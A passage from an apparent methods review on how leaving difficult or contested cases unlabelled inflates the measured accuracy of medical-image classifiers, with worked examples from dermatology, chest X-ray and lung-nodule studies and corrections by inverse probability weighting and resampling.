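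When each class could have its own spread, a model that assumed labels were missing purely at random was right 54.2% of the time. Accuracy was 54.8% for a model that assumed labels were missing only because of difficulty, and 61.4% for the mixed model. McLachlan and Wu did not compare these with a model trained on all the labels, so the example does not test the paradox. It suggests that a wrong account of why labels are missing can be almost as unhelpful as no account, but this is a single dataset with artificially withheld labels.

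None of this work uses images, and several of its conditions would be hard to meet with them. The theory describes classifiers with a few parameters and a distribution of known form for each class, not neural networks. It also requires that whether a label is missing depends on how difficult the case is for the classifier. A faint nodule may be clearly benign once someone has found it, so if labels were missing according to how hard the nodules are to see, the pattern of missing labels would carry little information about the boundary between benign and malignant.

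The indeterminate nodules in LIDC-IDRI fit the theory much better, because radiologists gave them a middle score for malignancy itself. A developer who kept the scans of these nodules in the training set without labels could in principle learn from the fact that experts could not decide. Benchmarks such as NoduleMNIST3D delete these nodules, so developers cannot learn from the missing labels.

A benchmark without those nodules would also not measure most of the benefit. A better-placed boundary changes the classifier's prediction only for cases between the old boundary and the new one, and experts found most of those cases ambiguous.

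## Measured accuracy on easy and difficult cases

Some medical test sets keep the cases that divided the experts and record how the experts voted. Evaluators can leave those cases out to calculate what the score would have been without their labels. The score usually rises by a few points. It is hard to tell how much of the rise occurs because the classifier is more accurate on the remaining cases, since reference labels are also less reliable when experts disagree.

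### Skin photographs and three dermatologists

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google program on about 2,300 skin cases from Stanford's remote consultation service. The program takes up to six photographs and some medical history, and ranks 419 possible conditions. Three dermatologists independently listed diagnoses for each case, and the condition that ranked highest overall became the reference label. The program's top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference label is among its three highest-ranked conditions. The Stanford dermatologists who had assessed the cases took the same test.

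These are the results for photographs taken by clinicians:

| Panel's first-choice diagnoses | Classifier | Stanford dermatologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two agree | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| None agree | 63.0% | 61.6% |

In the paper, the last group contains 40.7% of cases and each of the others contains 29.5%. With these proportions, the classifier's accuracy is 71.9% over all cases and 78.1% without the last group. Dropping that group also widens the dermatologists' lead from 2.4 to 5.0 points, because it is the only group in which the classifier outscores them.

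Those shares may be wrong, though, because they do not match the patient counts the paper prints beside them. 284 of 1,311 patients is 22%, not 41%. A separate description of the cases gives 459 of 1,447, or 32%.

| Share of cases without agreement | Classifier, all cases | Classifier, last group dropped | Dermatologists' lead, all cases | Lead, last group dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
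| 41% (printed percentages) | 71.9% | 78.1% | 2.4 points | 5.0 points |
| 22% (patient numbers beside them) | 75.0% | 78.4% | 3.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 32% (description of the cases) | 74.0% | 79.1% | 4.0 points | 6.5 points |

The widths of the confidence intervals around the accuracies roughly match a 41% share, but the paper's main results, 73.6% for the classifier and 78.7% for the dermatologists, fit the 32% share best. Rikhye and colleagues had removed some cases of common conditions beforehand and adjusted most results to compensate, which might explain part of the mismatch. With either share, dropping the cases without agreement inflates the classifier's accuracy by three to six points. It is less certain that dropping them widens the dermatologists' lead, because that lead is already 5.1 points in the main results, which include every case.

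On photographs taken by patients, the classifier's accuracy followed agreement among the three dermatologists less closely. It was 72.2% when all three agreed, 75.7% when two did and 61.6% when none did. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that unanimous cases were easier for the classifier than those on which two agreed. By contrast, the Stanford dermatologists' accuracy fell steadily across the three groups, from 94.9% to 87.3% to 72.9%.

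The mix of conditions in the test set affected the score more than ambiguity did. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the clinician-photographed cases to match the mix of conditions in the classifier's training data, its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 83.6%. A test set that leaves out unfamiliar conditions could therefore overstate accuracy more than one that leaves out the cases dermatologists disagree about.

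The program is no longer recent, but a newer comparison had a similar result on who performs better. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians and 1,117 standardised cases, where an AI model beat less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists.

### Five votes on each chest X-ray

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used a finer measure of agreement. Five radiologists had voted on whether each of nine findings was present in 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and the majority vote served as the reference label. Three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models labeled the same X-rays. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which newer versions have since replaced.

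The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy on cases where the five voters had all agreed and 63% on cases where they had split three to two. Each finding is either present or absent, so random guessing would average 50%. The table shows the three findings with full results in the paper's main text.

| Finding | Vote | X-rays | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 | Radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
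| Enlarged heart | 3 to 2 | 142 | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| | 4 to 1 | 196 | 72% | 71% | 79% |
| | 5 to 0 | 162 | 91% | 90% | 98% |
| Lung opacity | 3 to 2 | 106 | 59% | 58% | 62% |
| | 4 to 1 | 125 | 82% | 79% | 83% |
| | 5 to 0 | 269 | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3 to 2 | 50 | 62% | 60% | 67% |
| | 4 to 1 | 105 | 77% | 76% | 90% |
| | 5 to 0 | 345 | 72% | 72% | 98% |

The radiologists' lead is mostly larger on cases where the voters agreed. Their lead over Gemini 3 grows from 3 to 7 points for both enlarged hearts and lung opacity, and from 5 to 26 points for support devices. The exception is their lead over GPT-5.1 on enlarged hearts, which shrinks from 10 to 8 points.

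If the labels of all cases decided by a three-to-two vote had been withheld, Gemini 3's accuracy would have risen from 75% to 81% for enlarged hearts and from 81% to 87% for lung opacity. For support devices it would have risen only from 72% to 73%, because the vote was rarely close and the model did nearly as badly on the X-rays that every radiologist found obvious. The radiologists' scores would have risen by 3 to 7 points. Their lead over the model would have changed little, going from 6 to 7 points for enlarged hearts, staying at 5 for lung opacity, and going from 21 to 23 for support devices, because the withheld cases were the ones on which both did worst.

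Elangovan and colleagues put more weight on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. On this measure, Gemini 3 trails the radiologists by only 2 points for enlarged hearts overall, but by 35 points on the unanimous X-rays. The 35-point gap is uncertain because only six of those 162 X-rays (3.7%) show an enlarged heart according to the vote. The accuracy gap on the same images is 7 points.

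Difficulty and class can overlap strongly. According to the majority labels, 151 of the 500 X-rays show an enlarged heart, and 72 of those had a three-to-two vote. Withholding the contested labels would therefore remove nearly half of the positive cases, and keeping only the unanimous ones would remove all but six, or 96%. Most of the remaining X-rays would be ones unanimously labeled normal.

The same paper reports results on about 200,000 mammograms, each read by two doctors, with a third opinion settling disagreements. These results are less informative about human performance because there was no independent doctor to test. The "human" answers were instead drawn from the labels that also defined the correct answer, so the simulated human necessarily scores 100% on undisputed mammograms.

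### How much of the drop comes from the label

Elangovan and colleagues point out that if five radiologists split three to two on an X-ray, a sixth from the same pool should side with the majority about 60% of the time. The three extra radiologists agreed with the majority at close to that rate on contested X-rays. A radiologist who scores 63% on these X-rays has therefore not necessarily misjudged the other 37%, since the majority could often have been wrong and the dissenters right.

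A simple model gives a sense of the proportions. Suppose every X-ray has a true answer, the finding is present in half of the contested cases (roughly true for enlarged hearts and lung opacity), and each radiologist is independently right with probability r. After a three-to-two vote, the majority is right with probability

r³(1 − r)² / [r³(1 − r)² + r²(1 − r)³] = r

Two of the three majority votes cancel the two dissenting ones, so the label is only as reliable as a single radiologist. Another radiologist matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

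measured accuracy = r² + (1 − r)²

A measured accuracy of 63% corresponds to a true accuracy, r, of about 75.5%. Unanimous labels are almost always right in this model, so the 95% accuracy measured on X-rays with unanimous labels needs no correction. About 20 points of the 32-point drop would then come from real difficulty and 12 from unreliable labels.

The same correction applies to a classifier. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the classifier's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, then

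measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e

If the label error rate e is 24.5%, Gemini 3's measured accuracy of 59% on contested lung opacities would correspond to a true accuracy of about 68%. Dropping those cases would then overstate its overall accuracy by about 4 points instead of 6.

Label errors also multiply the measured difference between any two test-takers by 1 − 2e, which is about a half here. A measured 3-point lead on contested X-rays would therefore be a true lead of about 6 points, close to the 7 points on unanimous ones. So for enlarged hearts and lung opacity, the radiologists' advantage over Gemini 3 may not narrow at all on difficult cases. For support devices, the corrected lead of 10 points on contested X-rays is still far below the 26 points on unanimous ones, although the 10-point figure is based on 50 X-rays.

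Rankings of programs on contested cases may be unreliable. Elangovan and colleagues found that the older Gemini 2.5 outscored Gemini 3 on labels decided by a three-to-two vote but fell behind it on unanimous ones, and they trust the second comparison. Leaving out contested cases inflates the absolute score, but it can show more clearly which program is better at the remaining cases.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the panel and the classifier make independent errors. If an image misleads both in the same way, the measured accuracy will be too high instead of too low. For example, a type of rash might be eczema in 60% of patients and psoriasis in 40%, with no way to tell which from a photograph. If the panel and the classifier both always choose eczema, the classifier will score 100%, but its diagnosis will be correct for only 60% of the patients.

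Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) address this second kind of error in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They replace the single reference label with many possible ones. They estimate a probability for each condition from the dermatologists' lists of diagnoses, using a parameter that sets how much to trust the dermatologists. They then draw many sets of probabilities consistent with those lists, take the top condition in each, and average the classifier's score over the draws. If nearly all draws produce the same label, the case counts almost as it would with a single reference label. If half produce eczema and half psoriasis, a classifier that answers eczema gets half a point.

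Stutz and colleagues report that the usual single-label method "severely over-estimates performance" on skin photographs, and that the adjusted figures change by several percentage points depending on how reliable the dermatologists are assumed to be. The problem is much smaller for everyday photographs. In a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image, sampling left the top label in appreciable doubt for only 178 test images.

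Unreliable labels can bias measured accuracy in either direction. They make it too low if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, and too high if the classifier has learned to make the same mistakes. Most classifiers are trained on the judgements of doctors similar to those on the panel, so they probably make both kinds of mistake, and the two effects cannot be separated using the panel's votes alone.

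Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, calculate the score from the readers' votes. An image that six of ten readers call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. They compared four neural networks this way on nine tasks, three involving skin lesions and six involving chest X-rays. Scores were lower than with majority labels, and on several tasks a different network came first. The rankings were also more stable on bootstrapped annotations (random redraws of the readers' answers).

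The method itself causes part of the fall in scores. If every image had a six-to-four vote, no ordering of the images could score an area under the ROC curve above about 0.5 on this measure, so a lower score does not by itself show that the higher one was inflated. The changes in ranking are better evidence, but with only four networks per task, a small shift in one score can change the order.

Even a single reader may label the same case differently on different occasions. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, analysed five readers who marked cell nuclei in breast tissue with and without suggestions from an algorithm. Readers changed their answer in 19.6% of the 5,188 cases where they assessed the same nucleus under both conditions. A separate program still agreed with the readers 54.7% of the time under either condition, because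 readers switched to its answer about as often as they switched away from it.

Olayinka then estimated how often the program would agree with a new reader. The estimates ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on how the model treated differences between readers and on other assumptions, such as whether the program and the readers tended to make the same mistakes. This range is several times wider than the change from dropping difficult cases in the skin and X-ray studies, though it is based on data from only five patients.

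### Difficult lesions with a biopsy

Cino and colleagues found that dermatologists did worse on skin images that every network had misclassified. Of the 254 difficult images whose label source they could trace, 245 had been labelled by biopsy, in which tissue is examined under a microscope. The study is useful here because a biopsy label does not depend on whether doctors agreed about the photograph.

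With these labels, the dermatologists' majority diagnosis was correct for 66.2% of the easy images and 29.6% of the difficult ones. The majority correctly diagnosed five of the eight basal cell carcinomas in the easy group and none of the 14 in the difficult group. Agreement between the dermatologists and the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement), fell from 0.61 on the easy images to 0.08 on the difficult ones. Agreement among the dermatologists, on a similar measure, fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. On the difficult images, they therefore agreed more with one another than with the biopsy results, as would be expected if they made the same mistakes.

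The accuracy figures also exclude some difficult cases. Cino and colleagues counted an image only if the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis, and they discarded answers that expressed uncertainty. The published tables of diagnoses add up to 74 of the 80 easy images but only 152 of the 190 difficult ones, so a fifth of the difficult images are missing, which the original accuracy figures do not show. If the missing images count as failures, accuracy falls to 61% on the easy images and 24% on the difficult ones, and the gap stays about the same.

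A biopsy diagnosis can also be wrong. Lionetti and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 60 melanoma cases in which agreement between pathologists had a kappa of only about 0.5. Some of the 245 labels may be wrong, and the images that five networks and most dermatologists classify differently from their labels are a natural place to look for errors.

All five networks misclassified the same 823 of the roughly 25,000 images in ISIC 2019. Random errors at the same rates would have produced at most about three such images. Removing all 823 would raise the measured accuracy of a network that is 85% accurate to about 88%. This is the largest gain possible from withholding that many labels, because the network misclassified every removed image. Removing the same number of images that dermatologists find difficult would raise measured accuracy less, because the networks classify some of those correctly.

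The difficult images also give some evidence about selective biopsy. In HAM10000, the part of the collection with known label sources, about 5,340 images have a biopsy label and 4,680 do not. If the nine difficult images without a biopsy all come from HAM10000, the images that every network misclassified make up 4.6% of those with a biopsy label and 0.2% of those without. Much of this difference must come from class, since the lesions without a biopsy are mainly ordinary moles, which were also the most common class in training. But the difference also fits the suspicion that follow-up and expert consensus supply labels mainly for lesions that are easy to classify.

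### Lung nodules with and without the middle score

Researchers who keep the indeterminate nodules in the lung nodule collection LIDC-IDRI must decide what the correct labels are. *Probabilistic Radiomics* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this decision for the test set by scoring only the less ambiguous nodules. It compares two versions of the same network, one trained on all 2,635 nodules and the other on the 1,183 less ambiguous ones. The version trained on all the nodules was slightly more accurate, at 91.5% against 90.9%. Neither figure measures accuracy on the other 1,452 nodules, which are the majority of the collection.

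*Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways of handling nodules with an average malignancy score of 3. The study started with 686 solid nodules on which the radiologists' scores were fairly close, and 338 of these had an average score of 3. The second column of the table shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common class.

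| Nodules with the middle score | Always choosing the common class | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the ROC curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 54% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 87.2% | 0.905 |
| Counted as benign | 77% | 86.9% | 58.5% | 95.4% | 0.875 |
| Counted as malignant | 72% | 80.2% | 90.6% | 52.9% | 0.810 |

Accuracy is highest when the ambiguous nodules are included as benign, because benign nodules then make up 77% of the set and a classifier that tends to predict "benign" scores well. However, its sensitivity falls to 58.5%. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the class proportions, is highest when the ambiguous nodules are excluded. It falls by 3 points if they count as benign and by nearly 10 if they count as malignant.

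These differences do not isolate the effect of withholding test labels, because Zhang and colleagues trained a new classifier for each row. The "correct" answer for the middle group is also arbitrary in two of the rows. Even the full set of 686 lacks some of the hardest cases, because the selection had already removed 233 solid nodules on which the radiologists disagreed too much.

The paper's second test set contains 330 nodules that surgeons at Shanghai Chest Hospital had removed, half of them malignant and half benign, with labels from pathology instead of radiologists' scores. The accuracy of the classifier trained on LIDC-IDRI without the middle scores fell from 82% to 60% on these nodules. Its sensitivity rose to 89%, but its specificity fell from 87% to 32%, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.905 to 0.707.

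The 22-point fall cannot be attributed to the exclusion of ambiguous nodules alone, because the scans also come from another hospital in another country, and the labels come from pathology instead of radiologists' impressions. The benign nodules are also unusual. Surgeons presumably removed most of them because cancer could not be ruled out, so the classifier, which calls two-thirds of them malignant, is making errors on cases that doctors also found difficult.

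When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on some of the surgical nodules and tested it on others, its accuracy was still only 61.5%, which suggests that the change of hospital is not the whole explanation. Their most elaborate model, trained on both collections, reached 70.6%. Small training sets limited these 2022 networks, and current programs might do better. But programs at the time commonly scored around 90% on LIDC-IDRI, and nothing in the surgical results suggests that they could have come close to that on nodules worrying enough to remove.

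### Subgroups that the labels do not name

A class can also contain difficult cases that are not recorded as difficult. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups that a classifier handles differently. A radiologist had to go back and label the subgroups before anyone could measure the effect.

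In one experiment, a program detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on pelvic X-rays but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The subtle fractures accounted for about four of the program's twelve misses, but withholding them would have raised the measured sensitivity to just 98.6%, because they were only 6% of the total. A small bias in overall sensitivity therefore does not mean that the withheld cases were unimportant to patients.

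The second example is a classifier that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a drain, and 80% of the positive X-rays in the test set already showed one. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, probably because the classifier had learned to recognise the drain. A screening program needs to find the patients without one.

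If the untreated cases had lost their labels, the measured area would have been 0.94. The published area for all cases is 0.87, which would make the bias 7 points. However, if both subgroups were compared with the same negative X-rays, the overall area should be the weighted average of the subgroup areas, about 0.91, and the bias would be 3 points. The paper does not explain the difference between 0.87 and 0.91.

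Here, too, a low score can reflect incorrect labels. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the area under the ROC curve was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. But a radiologist who reviewed the collection found that the original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. A program that correctly flagged degenerative joint disease would therefore often have been scored as wrong.

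Later work has tried to separate the effects of overlapping subgroups. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found more missed abnormalities on mammograms with architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without an obvious lump. The association remained after accounting for breast density, race and age. If radiologists also find such cases hard to label, a test set could lose many of them without any change in the patients' recorded characteristics.

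### Blurred images and refused cases

When a classifier can leave cases unanswered and the evaluation ignores them, the remaining test set can be easier. The network in *Probabilistic Radiomics* first outlines the nodule and does not classify it if the outline is too small. The better version left 73 nodules unclassified, and the evaluation ignored them. If all 73 were among the 1,183 test nodules and counted as errors, its accuracy would be about 86%, not 91.5%. The actual drop is probably smaller, since the network would often be right if it had to classify them. Still, the possible drop is far larger than the 0.6-point improvement that the paper reports from training on ambiguous nodules.

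In the meta-analysis of heart scans described earlier, the treatment of unreadable images made a similar difference.

Removing poor images automatically can also discard many good ones. Dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues judged 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to assess, and such images were more common in the difficult group. The researchers then built a blur score from two standard image filters. One threshold removed 61% of the poor images and 26% of the good ones, and a stricter threshold removed 83% and 37%. Cleaning a test set this way would withhold far more readable images than unreadable ones. The effect of withholding those readable images on the score would depend on whether smooth, low-contrast lesions are easier or harder to classify than the rest.

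### Direct measurements of the bias

Most of the changes in this section are calculated from published subgroup results. Rikhye and colleagues and Elangovan and colleagues scored every case and reported the groups separately, but did not set out to withhold test labels and compare the naive estimate with the full one. Zhang and colleagues did remove the ambiguous nodules, but from both training and testing. The polyp study described earlier comes closest to a direct measurement on medical images, because it scored one classifier on the whole test set and on the high-agreement images alone. The area under the ROC curve differed by about 8 points.

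Real labelling doesn't usually exclude every contested case. An experiment could imitate this by giving each test case a probability of being labelled that depends on the experts' votes. For lung opacity in CheXpert, suppose 90% of the X-rays with a five-to-zero or four-to-one vote keep their labels, but only 10% of those with a three-to-two vote do. The expected naive accuracy of Gemini 3 is then 86%, compared with 81% on all 500 X-rays and 87% when every contested label is removed. Keeping one in ten contested labels therefore reduces the bias by less than one percentage point.

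## Correcting the estimate by reweighting the labelled cases

In the lung opacity example, about 11 of the 106 contested X-rays would keep their labels, which is enough to correct the bias. If each of the 11 counts ten times, together they represent all 106, and Gemini 3's expected accuracy falls from 86% back to 81%. This applies inverse probability weighting, which Sportisse and colleagues used to correct a training loss, to the test score of a trained classifier.

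### Weighting the nodule scores

In the hypothetical set of 1,000 lung nodules, 540 of the 600 obvious nodules and 40 of the 400 subtle ones have labels. The classifier's true accuracy is 85% and its naive accuracy is 93.3%.

The correction starts with the labelling probabilities. With two kinds of nodule, counting is enough: 540/600 = 0.9 for obvious nodules and 40/400 = 0.1 for subtle ones. If labelling depends on several recorded features, the usual tool is logistic regression, for example

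log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × subtlety score + c × diameter

where p is the labelling probability. The regression uses all 1,000 nodules and predicts whether a nodule has a label, so it does not need to know which nodules are malignant.

Each labelled obvious nodule then gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each labelled subtle nodule a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The corrected score is

weighted accuracy = total weight of the labelled cases classified correctly / total weight of all labelled cases

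= (513/0.9 + 28/0.1) / (540/0.9 + 40/0.1) = (570 + 280) / 1,000 = 85%

Dividing by the total weight matters when chance produces more or fewer labels than expected. Suppose 50 subtle nodules happened to get labels and the classifier got 35 of them right. With the original weights, the numerator would be 570 + 350 = 920. Dividing by the 1,000 nodules would give 92%, while dividing by the total weight of 1,100 would give 83.6%.

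Estimating the labelling probability from the observed counts works better. With 50 labels among 400 subtle nodules, the observed probability is 0.125, and the weighted accuracy is exactly 85% again. An estimated probability can be more useful than the true one because it adjusts for how many cases happened to be labelled. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) note in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* that estimating the probabilities can reduce the variance of the result.

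The same weights correct other scores. For sensitivity, both sums include only malignant cases. In the earlier version of the example, a fifth of each group is malignant. The classifier finds 99 of the 108 labelled obvious cancers and 4 of the 8 labelled subtle ones. The naive sensitivity is 103/116, or 88.8%, and the weighted sensitivity is (110 + 40) / (120 + 80), or 75%, which is correct. For the area under the ROC curve, each pair of a malignant and a benign nodule is weighted by the product of their weights, so a pair of subtle nodules has a weight of 100 and a pair of obvious ones has a weight of 1.23.

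### The loss of precision

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 1 point for the naive accuracy and about 3 points for the weighted one:

standard error = √(0.6² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 540 + 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 0.030

The second term, for subtle nodules, accounts for 96% of the variance because 40 labelled nodules represent 400. Labelling the remaining 60 obvious nodules would hardly change the standard error, while labelling another 40 subtle ones would reduce it to about 2 points.

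The weighted estimate is still better than the naive one. Its 95% interval, 79% to 91%, is wide but contains the true accuracy. The naive estimate was about as close to the truth as an estimate from a random sample of 19 nodules would be, and the weighted estimate is about as close as one from a random sample of 145. That is a quarter of the 580 labels, so weighting cannot make a badly selected test set as informative as a well-selected one of the same size.

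The sensitivity estimate loses more precision because only eight subtle cancers have labels. Its standard error rises from about 3 points to about 7, and detecting one more or one fewer of these cancers changes the estimate by 5 points.

### Wrong labelling probabilities

The correction depends on accurate probabilities. The table shows the effect of using the right probability for obvious nodules and a wrong one for subtle nodules.

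| Probability used for subtle nodules | Weight | Total weight | Weighted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1,400 | 80.7% |
| 0.1 (correct) | 10 | 1,000 | 85.0% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 800 | 88.8% |
| 0.9 (same as obvious nodules) | 1.11 | 644 | 93.3% |

Overestimating the labelling probability by a factor of two halves the weight and leaves almost half of the bias in place. This mistake could come from using another hospital's labelling rate, or from a regression that fits most nodules well but the subtle ones badly. An evaluator can check for it by adding up the weights. The total should be close to the number of cases in the collection, so a total of 800 for 1,000 nodules means that something is wrong.

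### Selective biopsy

In medicine, the most thoroughly studied use of these weights is correcting verification bias, the error that selective biopsy causes. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a 2008 simulation study by Cronin and Vickers, starts from a made-up cancer screening programme with 500 patients.

| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Weight | Estimated cancers among all | Estimated cancer-free |
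| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 1.33 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 350 |

Among the biopsied patients, the naive sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and the naive specificity is 35/60, or 58%. After weighting, sensitivity is 66.7/116.7, or 57%, and specificity is 350/383.3, or 91%. The naive figures make the test look as if it rarely misses a cancer and raises many false alarms, when it actually misses many cancers and raises few false alarms. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 83%.

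Begg and Greenes reached the same result in 1983 by a different route. If the decision to biopsy depends only on the imaging result, the cancer rate among biopsied patients with abnormal images, 50/75, applies to all 100 such patients, and the rate of 5/40 applies to all 400 patients with normal images. Bayes' rule then turns these rates into a sensitivity:

sensitivity = (0.2 × 50/75) / (0.2 × 50/75 + 0.8 × 5/40) = 0.57

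where 0.2 and 0.8 are the shares of patients with abnormal and normal images. When the labelling probability depends only on a positive or negative test result, this calculation and inverse probability weighting give identical answers.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, counted 48 statistical methods that correct for verification bias while leaving the unverified patients unverified, but listed only five articles that had applied them to clinical data. They suggest the methods are rarely used because they are too complex, or because the mathematicians who develop them have too little contact with clinical researchers.

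AI evaluations have begun to include the correction. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a study of AI for detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans, includes inverse probability weighting as a secondary analysis because biopsy rates differ between the score categories that radiologists assign. Weights that depend on the category alone will correct the bias only if biopsied and unbiopsied men in the same category have similar cancer rates.

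### When the labelled set contains few missed cancers

In the screening example, each of the five missed cancers counts as ten patients, so the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on how many missed cancers the 40 biopsies happen to find.

| Cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images | Corrected sensitivity |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
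| 0 | 100% |

A single patient can therefore change the estimated sensitivity of a 500-patient study by 10 points or more. If 5 of 40 biopsies find cancer, the 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate is 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 40% to 80%.

Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the disease. The test had a true area under the ROC curve of 0.75, and people with higher test results were more likely to be verified. They corrected 2,000 simulated studies for each pattern of verification. The last column shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval (calculated by repeatedly resampling the data) contained 0.75.

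| Share verified | Lowest tenth of test results | Highest tenth | Average corrected area | Middle 95% of corrected areas | Intervals containing 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.750 | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 60% | 16% | 94.5% | 0.750 | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 30% | 3% | 74% | 0.752 | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 34% | 0.758 | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 14.4% | 0.751 | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
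| 60% | almost none | 100% | 0.728 | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The correction is nearly unbiased in most of these settings, but the estimate from a single study can still be far off. In the fourth row, doctors verify about three of the 500 people with the lowest results, so one case of disease among those three would count as about 167 cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a study of 5,000 people with this pattern of verification is only as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

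The last two rows show that the spread of the labels matters more than their number. Verifying 10% of people fairly evenly gives a better estimate than verifying 60% of people but almost nobody with a low result. A medical image benchmark with thousands of labelled easy cases and only a few labelled difficult ones would have the same weakness.

In published studies too, the corrected sensitivity can depend on a single case. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The corrected sensitivity was 100% because none of the verified women with a negative test had the disease. If one had, it would have been 70%. Resampling the data would not have revealed this uncertainty, because the original sample had no verified missed cases to draw. By contrast, a study of heart scans had 32 verified false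 negatives, and changing that number to 25 or 40 moves its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only 3 points.

A recent, well-designed school screening study shows the same fragility. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*, screened 5,026 students for curvature of the spine with a physical examination and an AI system that analyses 3D scans of the back. All 185 students who remained positive after a second screening had an X-ray, which confirmed 160 cases. The researchers also X-rayed a random sample of 300 of the 4,841 negative students and found two more cases.

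Each of those two counts as 4,841/300, or about 16 students. The sensitivity falls from a naive 98.8% to 83.2%, while the specificity rises from 92.3% to 99.5%. Random selection makes the correction valid, but two missed cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for 2 in 300 is roughly 0.1% to 2.4%, so the true sensitivity could be from about 58% to 98%.

### Correcting by resampling

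A researcher can use the weights to draw new datasets from the labelled cases instead of attaching a weight to each case. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, adapted this idea from ecology. Their method draws verified (labelled) patients at random, with replacement, and gives each patient a chance of selection proportional to one divided by their probability of being verified. It draws 1,000 datasets, each the same size as the verified group, and averages the sensitivities and specificities calculated from them.

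Resampling is convenient because any standard formula or program can analyse the redrawn data without modification. In simulations, however, it had a larger standard error than plain weighting. Arifin and Yusof (2025) therefore proposed two new versions in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. The scaled version draws as many patients as there were in the whole study, counting both verified and unverified patients. The balanced version also draws equal numbers of people with and without the disease.

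They tested all three versions on simulated studies of 200 or 1,000 patients, with a disease prevalence of 10% or 40% and several combinations of sensitivity and specificity. Doctors decided whom to verify based only on the test result, verifying 80% of patients who tested positive and 40% of those who tested negative. The table shows the errors in estimated sensitivity, in percentage points, over 500 simulated studies with a prevalence of 10%, a true sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

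| Method | Bias, 200 patients | Standard error | Bias, 1,000 patients | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone verified | 0.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Naive estimate | +13.8 | 11.9 | +14.9 | 5.2 |
| Weighting, or Begg and Greenes | −0.2 | 14.3 | +0.1 | 6.5 |
| Inverse probability bootstrap | −0.1 | 21.4 | +0.4 | 9.9 |
| Scaled version | 0.0 | 17.8 | +0.2 | 8.0 |
| Scaled and balanced version | −0.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

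All the corrections remove the bias, and none of the resampling methods is more precise than plain weighting. Arifin and Yusof say the scaled versions of the bootstrap improve on the original because they redraw larger samples. But drawing 1,000 patients from about 460 verified ones adds no information about the disease.

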